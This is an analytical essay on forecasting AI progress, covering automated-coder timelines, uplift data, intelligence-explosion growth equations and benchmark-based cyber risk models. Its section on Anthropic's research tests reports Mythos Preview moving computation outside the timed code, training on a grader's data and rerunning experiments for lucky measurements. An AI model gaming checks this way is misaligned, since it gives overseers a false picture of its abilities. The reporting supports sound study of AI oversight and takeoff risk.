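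An AI Futures author replied that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that uplift data would narrow the range of dates much. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output, but argued that even rough uplift data make a date as late as 2049 less likely. He reasoned that if AI gave researchers little help at the start of 2025 and noticeable help a year later, automation must be rising steeply.

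By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to prefer uplift over time horizons and revenue for forecasting the automated coder. The simplest version of this forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

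This calculation depends much less on the threshold. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. But the date now depends heavily on the present level of uplift. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030. Nobody has measured uplift at AI companies well enough to rule out a value that low.

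The evidence on the rate is also poor. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the lower figure is a median for heavy users of its coding tool, and the higher one is a geometric mean from a different survey. People also misjudge their own uplift, as METR's first developer trial showed. Even a constant exaggeration would distort the estimated rate. If both figures were 20% too high, the true figures would be about 1.04 and 3.3, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 would fall from two months to little more than one. AI Futures allowed for some of these problems and used longer doubling times.

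All three methods produced similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three use the same projection of effective compute and the same people chose the parameters for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

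### How little data the forecasts have

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence available up to 12 August 2026. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, lack a compute estimate. The 35 systems with public weights all have one, but none has a METR time horizon.

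A forecaster can extrapolate the time-horizon trend by date without any compute figures. But Kwa and the AI Futures Project expect growth in computing power to slow. To estimate the effect on time horizons, they need to know how much of the past growth in time horizons came from computing power, which can't be determined from data on seven systems.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative observations in his record, or 73%, came from METR. This somewhat overstates the concentration, because the 52 observations appear to be two figures, for 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems, and METR derives both from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower the share to 58%. The exact percentages mean little, since the audit is a single-author preprint that covers only a selection of systems. The dependence on METR is still a weakness, because an error in its tasks or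 human completion times would affect much of the evidence at once, and there is no second long-running programme that could reveal it.

Changes to METR's task set can also change the measured trend. Costa compared results for seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of 5.5 months on the old version would therefore become about 4.6 months on the new one, with no change in the AI systems.

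That is most of the way to the 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted in April, when they switched versions. They list the new version's faster trend among their reasons. That trend may well be the better estimate, since the new version has more long tasks. But part of their revision probably reflects the change of test rather than faster progress than they had expected.

### How earlier forecasts have done

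Nobody can yet check a forecast of the automated coder against the outcome, because even the *AI 2027* scenario puts full coding automation in 2027. Only intermediate predictions can be checked so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, concluded that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. Participants in a separate forecasting survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Some of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so a good programmer working from the descriptions alone could expect to score below both predictions. The forecasters' error may therefore have been more about what score the benchmark allows than about AI's abilities. Both forecasts were too low on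 revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the scenario's $18 billion, and the survey participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

The 65% figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its predictions. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75% to 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the predicted pace compared with a typical run of the original model, but at 66% compared with the published graph, which contained an error. The low grade for uplift also came partly from a wrong starting point. The AI Futures Project explains that it had assumed too much uplift in early 2025 because the scenario came out before METR's trial showing a slowdown.

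The August 2026 estimate was higher, at between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, but it left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same order and at the same relative speed. Good results on the early steps are weak evidence for this assumption, because someone who expects the last steps to be much harder would have predicted the same results.

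Cotra revised her forecast of AI time horizons within weeks of making it. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours. Her original forecast implied a doubling every five to six months, and the new one about every three and a half. METR's early-2026 task set cannot show which forecast was closer.

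Her January estimate for the strategic question was a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her that this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 it felt about right to her again. A fourfold increase in the expected time horizon thus had little effect on the probability. Much of her remaining doubt concerns research judgement and creativity, which a time horizon for programming tasks doesn't measure.

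The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated progress, and none of these errors is large enough to settle whether to expect an automated coder in 2028 or in 2035.

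### Why people who see the same scores give such different dates

Forecasts disagree partly because people are forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers with two very different medians. The table compares these medians with the forecasts from 2026.

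| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland (April 2026) | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kwa (February 2026) | AI does 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
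| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

AI could replace an AI company's programmers long before it could replace lawyers, managers and therapists. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 could therefore both be right, though Kokotajlo and the panel would probably disagree about how soon the second milestone would follow the first.

The dates also depend on different conditions. The panel's typical estimate was an 80% chance that AI of that kind will arrive before 2100, and the 2050 median assumes that it will. Someone who held both views would put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 40%. The August forecasts from AI Futures assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays caused by regulation.

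Definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists partly because full automation of labour requires deployment as well as ability. But the AI Futures Project describes the later milestone as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which sounds like a question about ability. If machines outperformed people at every task, it is hard to see why occupations would take another 69 years to become automatable. More likely, many respondents hadn't thought the questions through. Sarma and colleagues note that wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

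Medians also don't show how uncertain forecasters are. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

People can also agree about future scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI notes that someone who regards benchmarks as a poor guide to human-level AI can have long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress. It considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

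Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model, milestone and data, yet their forecasts have not converged. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked which milestones would resolve their differences, both replied without naming any, and Lifland called the situation somewhat concerning.

The likelihood ratio helps explain why more scores have not led such forecasters to agree. Suppose one person thinks an automated coder needs a time horizon of a work month, another thinks it needs 125 work years, and both expect a doubling every four months. Their forecasts are May 2027 and November 2030. If a model with a horizon of 100 hours appears on schedule, both expected it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither has a reason to change their forecast. What happens after horizons pass a work month would help decide between them, if anyone can still measure horizons that long. If AI companies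 still depend on their programmers at that point, the lower threshold was wrong.

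## Whether benchmarks can show the start of a takeoff

AI progress could continue at about its present pace even if an automated coder arrived in 2028. Whether a takeoff follows depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

People also disagree about what a fast takeoff would look like. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes defining takeoff speed by effects in the world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and materials. Takeoff speed is then the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and will then produce centuries'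 worth of technology within months or less. People who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop also needs automated physical production, so it will build up over years and visible changes will come earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about extinction expect no takeoff at all.

Changes in physical technology would give good warning of a slow takeoff, but a fast takeoff would be well advanced before those changes appeared. An early sign of a fast takeoff would have to come from the AI systems themselves or from the companies that build them.

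### When research by AI makes progress accelerate

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who study the effects of automating AI research, use a growth equation from the economics of innovation. They are among the 22 authors of a paper that applies it to AI, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software and R is the research effort that goes into improving it. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. As in Kwa's model, β sets how much harder improvements become. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

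growth rate = R^λ × A^(−β)

With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows down as A rises, provided that β is above zero. Full automation changes this, because AI systems then do the research and R depends on A. If software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same chips, R is proportional to A and the equation becomes

growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the research. Researchers usually write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

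Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

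4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The data are also compatible with doublings that take longer and longer. Two of the three 90% credible intervals for r include values below 1, and one reaches down to 0.38. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take about nine years.

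Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of r could differ from the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, a rough proxy. Computing power also grew quickly at the same time, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make them too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates and found them inconclusive, though high enough that developers should prepare for explosive growth.

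It is also unclear what A should measure. If it measures how cheaply a company can run its AI systems, a higher A means more AI researchers, but not more intelligent ones. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is a model of a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Chan and colleagues consider a version in which better software produces more capable systems instead of more of them, but they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability. They acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

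The equation leaves out computing power, which researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for an explosion when the supply of computing is fixed:

| How well AI labour can replace computing in research | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily | λ > β |
| Moderately, with computing having a weight of γ | (1 − γ)λ > β |
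| Poorly | β < 0 |

The last condition is very demanding. If β were negative, improvements would become easier as the software got better, and a constant number of human researchers could have started an explosion without any automation.

The middle condition can also reverse the forecast. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, it holds only if computing's weight is below 28%. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess of 45%. Labour's weight would then be 55%, and 0.55 × 1.40 = 0.77, which is well below β, so progress would slow down after full automation. This assumes that 1.40 describes labour and computing together, which nobody has established. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but they don't know how far this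 will work for the largest models.

### What benchmark scores can contribute

No benchmark measures λ or β, which describe how the pace of improvement responds to more effort or better software. A score shows only how good a system is at one moment.

A series of scores can still supply part of an estimate. While software improves at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

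*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this kind of relation and takes growth in time horizons as evidence of rising capability. But bigger training runs have also lengthened time horizons, and only the share of the growth that came from better software belongs in the calculation. If the estimate is proportional to that share, cutting the assumed share from two-thirds to one-third could lower r from 1.4 to 0.7. METR's measurements can't determine the share, and they don't cover research effort.

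Benchmarks also contribute the first doubling time in the 17-month calculation, 4.5 months, which comes from Ho and colleagues' work on combining benchmark scores. If the first doubling took nine months instead, the whole process would take 34 months, but growth would still accelerate. Benchmark data can therefore affect estimates of how soon an explosion would happen after full automation, but they have much less bearing on whether it would happen.

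Tests of AI research tasks may be more relevant to whether a takeoff has started. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results from one such test, in which a model has to speed up code for training a language model. Mythos Preview made the code run 51.91 times as fast on average, compared with 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.53 times for Opus 4.5.

These figures describe the running time of one piece of code, not the speed of research. But suppose, generously, that AI speeds up all work of this kind 52-fold, and that such work makes up a fifth of AI research. If the other four-fifths take as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

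1 / (0.8 + 0.2/52) ≈ 1.24

Opus 4.5's result gives 1.23 by the same formula. The score tripled between the two models, while the overall speed of research rose by about 1%. Even an infinitely fast system would raise the total only to 1.25. For research to go twice as fast, AI would have to speed up about half of the work as much as it speeds up the benchmark task. The benchmark does not measure what share of the work resembles that task.

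Anthropic used to rely on its research tests to rule out danger, because a model that failed them lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up research dramatically. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. It reached the level that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work on every task, and the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that have one. Anthropic concluded that it can no longer use the tests to show that its models fall short of the danger threshold. A pass is weak evidence that a model has reached the threshold, because a model can do well on short, clearly defined exercises without being able to speed up research dramatically.

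The high scores also needed checking. On the training-code task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation into a part of the program that the test didn't time. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts it had flagged, and people checked the best remaining results by hand.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

A model crosses the automated research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because extra staff or computing power could also raise the pace.

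To look for such a change, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from this version are not comparable with Epoch AI's. For each of its own models that set a new record, Anthropic plotted the score at the model's best setting against time. It then fit one straight line before a chosen break point and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

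Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ almost entirely in the later slope, which depends on very few models. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6. If the same score had taken four months, the slope between the two models would have been half as steep.

Mythos Preview's score also has a wide margin of error, because few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic worries most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Comparing the slopes requires an interval scale, as does the claim that progress accelerated in 2024. The results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend, but they don't reliably show how much faster progress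 had become.

Anthropic argues that the index is most useful for ruling out acceleration. If capabilities overall are not improving any faster, AI can't be speeding them up. This works as a test for a large increase in pace, but AI's help could go unnoticed if it offsets a slowdown in hiring or computing.

The slope of benchmark scores is a poor test for the start of a takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. It defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. A company can pass that threshold before its progress looks any faster, and its progress can also be very fast without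 reaching it, so neither a flat slope nor a steep one shows whether amplification has begun.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling of the pace. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details of the research secret, although it gave external reviewers more information.

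Anthropic also investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it mostly examined claims of success, so this evidence is somewhat selective.

Anthropic also argues that the slope shows nothing about what Mythos Preview itself will contribute, because any acceleration that went into building it must have come from earlier models. Redwood Research replies that this should make people more worried, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one would probably cause an even larger one. Anthropic is right that the slope does not measure Mythos Preview's contribution, but Redwood's inference is the one that matters for a forecast.

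The most important disagreement is about productivity. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean of the answers was about 4. But it estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold.

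Redwood thinks a much smaller gain would be enough, provided that it applies to everything employees do. It defines such a gain by asking how much faster staff without AI would have to think, write, code and hold meetings for the company to get as much done. If that factor is X, Redwood's rough formula is

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

Redwood attributes two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The exponent is the weight of labour in research, and computing makes up the rest. Redwood is unsure about this weight and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

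| Weight of labour | Speed of progress if X = 1.55 | Speed of progress if X = 4 | X needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's figure of 40 would require a weight of about 0.25, which is below Redwood's range. Redwood estimates that under the AI Futures Model, the requirement would be about 8. Anthropic may have good reasons for a lower weight, but it does not explain them in its system card. If Anthropic has underestimated the weight, its threshold is much closer than it thinks.

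But Redwood doubts that the real gain is anywhere near 4. Its best guess is 1.55, and it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would say about 1.5. Survey respondents may have been describing gains on particular tasks, or on tasks that people would never have done without AI. Anthropic later said the survey was an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses. Such a poll can't support a precise figure, given how badly developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed.

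At a gain of 1.55, AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as without AI's help. Anthropic's method can't reliably detect a change that small, because moving the break point alone changes its result from 1.86 to 4.3. The benchmark trend is therefore almost useless for distinguishing Redwood's estimate from no acceleration by AI. Distinguishing them would require better measurements of what AI adds to research.

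Anthropic based its judgement mainly on its experience of working with Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. In one case, the model was given the task of speeding up a program and went on to run about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic admits that its judgement is hard for others to verify, and it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

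### What happened after Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later in April, was back near the old trend. It scored about 1 point above the line fitted to models up to Opus 4.6, whereas Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. That 5.8-point gap equals about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

This makes it more likely that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but shows little about whether the model was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview only since 24 February, so it had little time to influence Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't count as a new record and can't change the slope ratio.

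Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is more informative because by then Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos Preview or its successors for about seven months. Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is evidence against the most dramatic expectations from April, but it is compatible with speeds of progress below 2. All but one of the speeds in the table are below 2, including some that would matter a great deal over several years.

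The finding also depends on how Anthropic assigns credit. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index, but the index can't separate AI's contribution from the effects of human ideas and larger training runs.

### Measurements from inside AI companies

Some companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more demanding measure. It tracks the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

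By Kwa's formula, automating 26% of the original workload would make researchers 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as productive. The real gain could be much smaller, because people still have to supervise the AI, and some of the tasks it completes may be ones nobody would have bothered to do before. The index is also hard to verify. Anthropic has said it used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how those models rate the work could look like a change in the work itself.

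Still, the index bears more directly on the strategic question than a benchmark does, because it concerns the company's actual work. A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is evidence that AI is useful in research. It is much weaker evidence that each improvement makes the next one easier, since the same rise could occur whether λ is above or below β.

OpenAI's measurements on its own research tasks suggest more limited progress. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam considers progress on OpenAI's real research tasks flat. These results don't contradict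 the Anthropic index, because an AI system can take over a quarter of the work while still failing at the hardest problems. But if those problems delay all the other work, they determine how fast the research advances.

Unpublished research questions offer another test, because a model can't have read the answers. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outside testers gave it a machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. It found four, which would have taken an experienced research engineer several days to a week, whereas Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers noted that the task suited AI unusually well, because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback. Even so, Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

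Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often AI fails at research, but they suggest that judgement can still limit agents that are able to do all the engineering, and a test of engineering skill would miss this limit.

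### How strong the feedback loop is

The most direct attempt to combine such figures is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Better algorithms leave fewer easy improvements to find, but they also make AI systems more capable, which helps with later research. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvements by more than 1% once both effects are included.

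Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop through AI capabilities by multiplying the strengths of its links. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability makes research 0.5% more productive, the loop has a strength of 0.4. In the growth equation, the direct effect of better software is 1 − β, so the loop has to be stronger than β for growth to accelerate. With β near 1, a loop of 0.4 is far too weak. One weak link can therefore prevent a takeoff even if AI does extremely well on benchmarks.

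Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold gain and 9% to a 2.4-fold gain. The feedback from AI to AI research is thus too weak at present to sustain acceleration, but it seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

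The conclusion is only as reliable as the reports of uplift behind it. Suppose that over ten ECI points, AI took researchers from no gain to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey. Uplift would then have grown 15% per point, which is right at the threshold. If the true gain was 1.55-fold, as Redwood guesses, uplift would have grown only about 4.5% per point with the same benchmark scores.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI companies may improve their systems narrowly. A system could keep getting better at the optimisation problems in AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. AI progress could then take off while the rest of the economy changes little, provided those problems cover what AI research needs. If they cover only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, research will stall on the others. A system could score highly on AI research benchmarks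 in either case.

### The objection that the argument rests on benchmark gains

Critics object that arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on benchmark gains alone. Some writers conclude from fast-rising scores on science questions, bug fixes and machine-learning exercises that AI will soon surpass the best human researchers in every important field. The critics point out that nobody has shown that success on these tests predicts success across all of research.

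This objection is right about any argument that infers an intelligence explosion directly from benchmark scores, and about part of Chan and colleagues' case. They mention extrapolations of METR's trend in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call these tentative. That trend comes from clean programming tasks and leaves out research judgement.

But the case for acceleration after automation rests not only on benchmark scores but also on historical data about how software progress has responded to research effort, and on evidence that AI companies already hand over much of their work to AI. The historical data are thin, and the critics have good reason to doubt that three subfields can represent all of AI research. The better criticism is therefore that nobody knows whether λ exceeds β. Ho and Whitfill note that experts disagree wildly about the feedback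 loop, and they call for experiments. For instance, giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power would show how much computing power limits progress, which more benchmark scores can't show.

Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report the data needed for these calculations. To estimate the likelihood of an explosion, this data would include how companies divide their research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest detecting the start of an explosion by tracking the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms improve.

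Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, describe similar proposals from Cotra. She thinks the share of code written by AI is less informative than the share of changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, because the second shows where people have largely left the process. She would also like to know how much decision-making authority AI systems have inside companies, and wants the companies to run randomised trials when they introduce new tools internally.

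Even a perfect benchmark could be useless as a warning if companies keep their best systems secret. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company could withhold its best systems and release ones only slightly better than its competitors'. Cotra suggests that companies should publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the pace of progress doubles after about nine months and reaches ten times its starting level about seven months later. With quarterly reports, outsiders would see only two or three sets of results between those two points.

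## From test scores to the risk of misuse

AI could be dangerous even without speeding up its own development. People could use existing systems to break into computers or make biological weapons, so developers and governments test models for abilities that would help with either. A high score on such a test does not measure harm, because harm also depends on how many people want to attack, how often they try, what obstacles they face and how much damage a successful attack does.

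### How a risk model calculates harm

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to put these factors together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm per year = N × a × p × D

where N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. An attack usually takes several steps and fails if any of them fails, so

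p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each of these is the probability of getting through a step for an attacker who has got through the previous ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how a better AI system can increase expected harm. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, and each attack requires three steps with success rates of 50%, 25% and 40%. Then 5% of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose AI doubles the success rate of the second step to 50% and everything else stays the same. The overall success rate and the expected harm both double, to 10% and $200 million a year.

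If attackers already get through a step 90% of the time, perfect AI help with that step would raise the harm by only 11%. A benchmark is therefore most informative when it tests the step that stops most attackers.

The other factors would probably soon change. If the higher success rate attracted 50 more groups, the harm would rise to $300 million. If defenders instead halved the success rate of the third step, the harm would fall back to $100 million. A test of the AI system does not measure either of these responses.

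Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the four is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of four.

### Asking experts what a score means

The hard part is deciding how much a given benchmark score should change each factor. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used an online workshop to try this for a single step. Experts estimated a hypothetical criminal group's chance of developing and deploying working malware in an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

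The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. The organisers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that was the hardest puzzle their AI could solve.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and another two left after an hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but two had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the organisers excluded their answers. The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write an estimate, five to discuss it with their group, and two and a half to revise. The table shows the average revised estimates of the five experts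 with usable answers on all five puzzles.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The range is wide mostly because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike a self-contained puzzle, and that few people know how to get good results from AI.

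For the hardest puzzle, estimates within each group differed by at most five points, while the groups were more than 30 points apart. The experts had listened to their own group throughout, so their estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. In the invented example, Group B's 38% would raise the annual harm from $100 million to $152 million, and Group A's 72% would raise it to about $287 million. More precise Cybench scores would not narrow that gap, because both groups were told to assume the same result.

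The procedure may also have pushed the estimates up. Some participants said seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to give a higher number each time. Participants also made different assumptions about the company's defences and whether the AI could solve the puzzle reliably or only once.

### From one step to nine kinds of attack

SaferAI's method, published in December 2025, addresses some of these problems. For each factor, researchers choose the most relevant benchmark and pick about five of its tasks, from easy to hard. Each task represents a level of capability, and the experts estimate the factor at each level. Murray and colleagues specify that an AI at a given level solves that level's task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at harder tasks.

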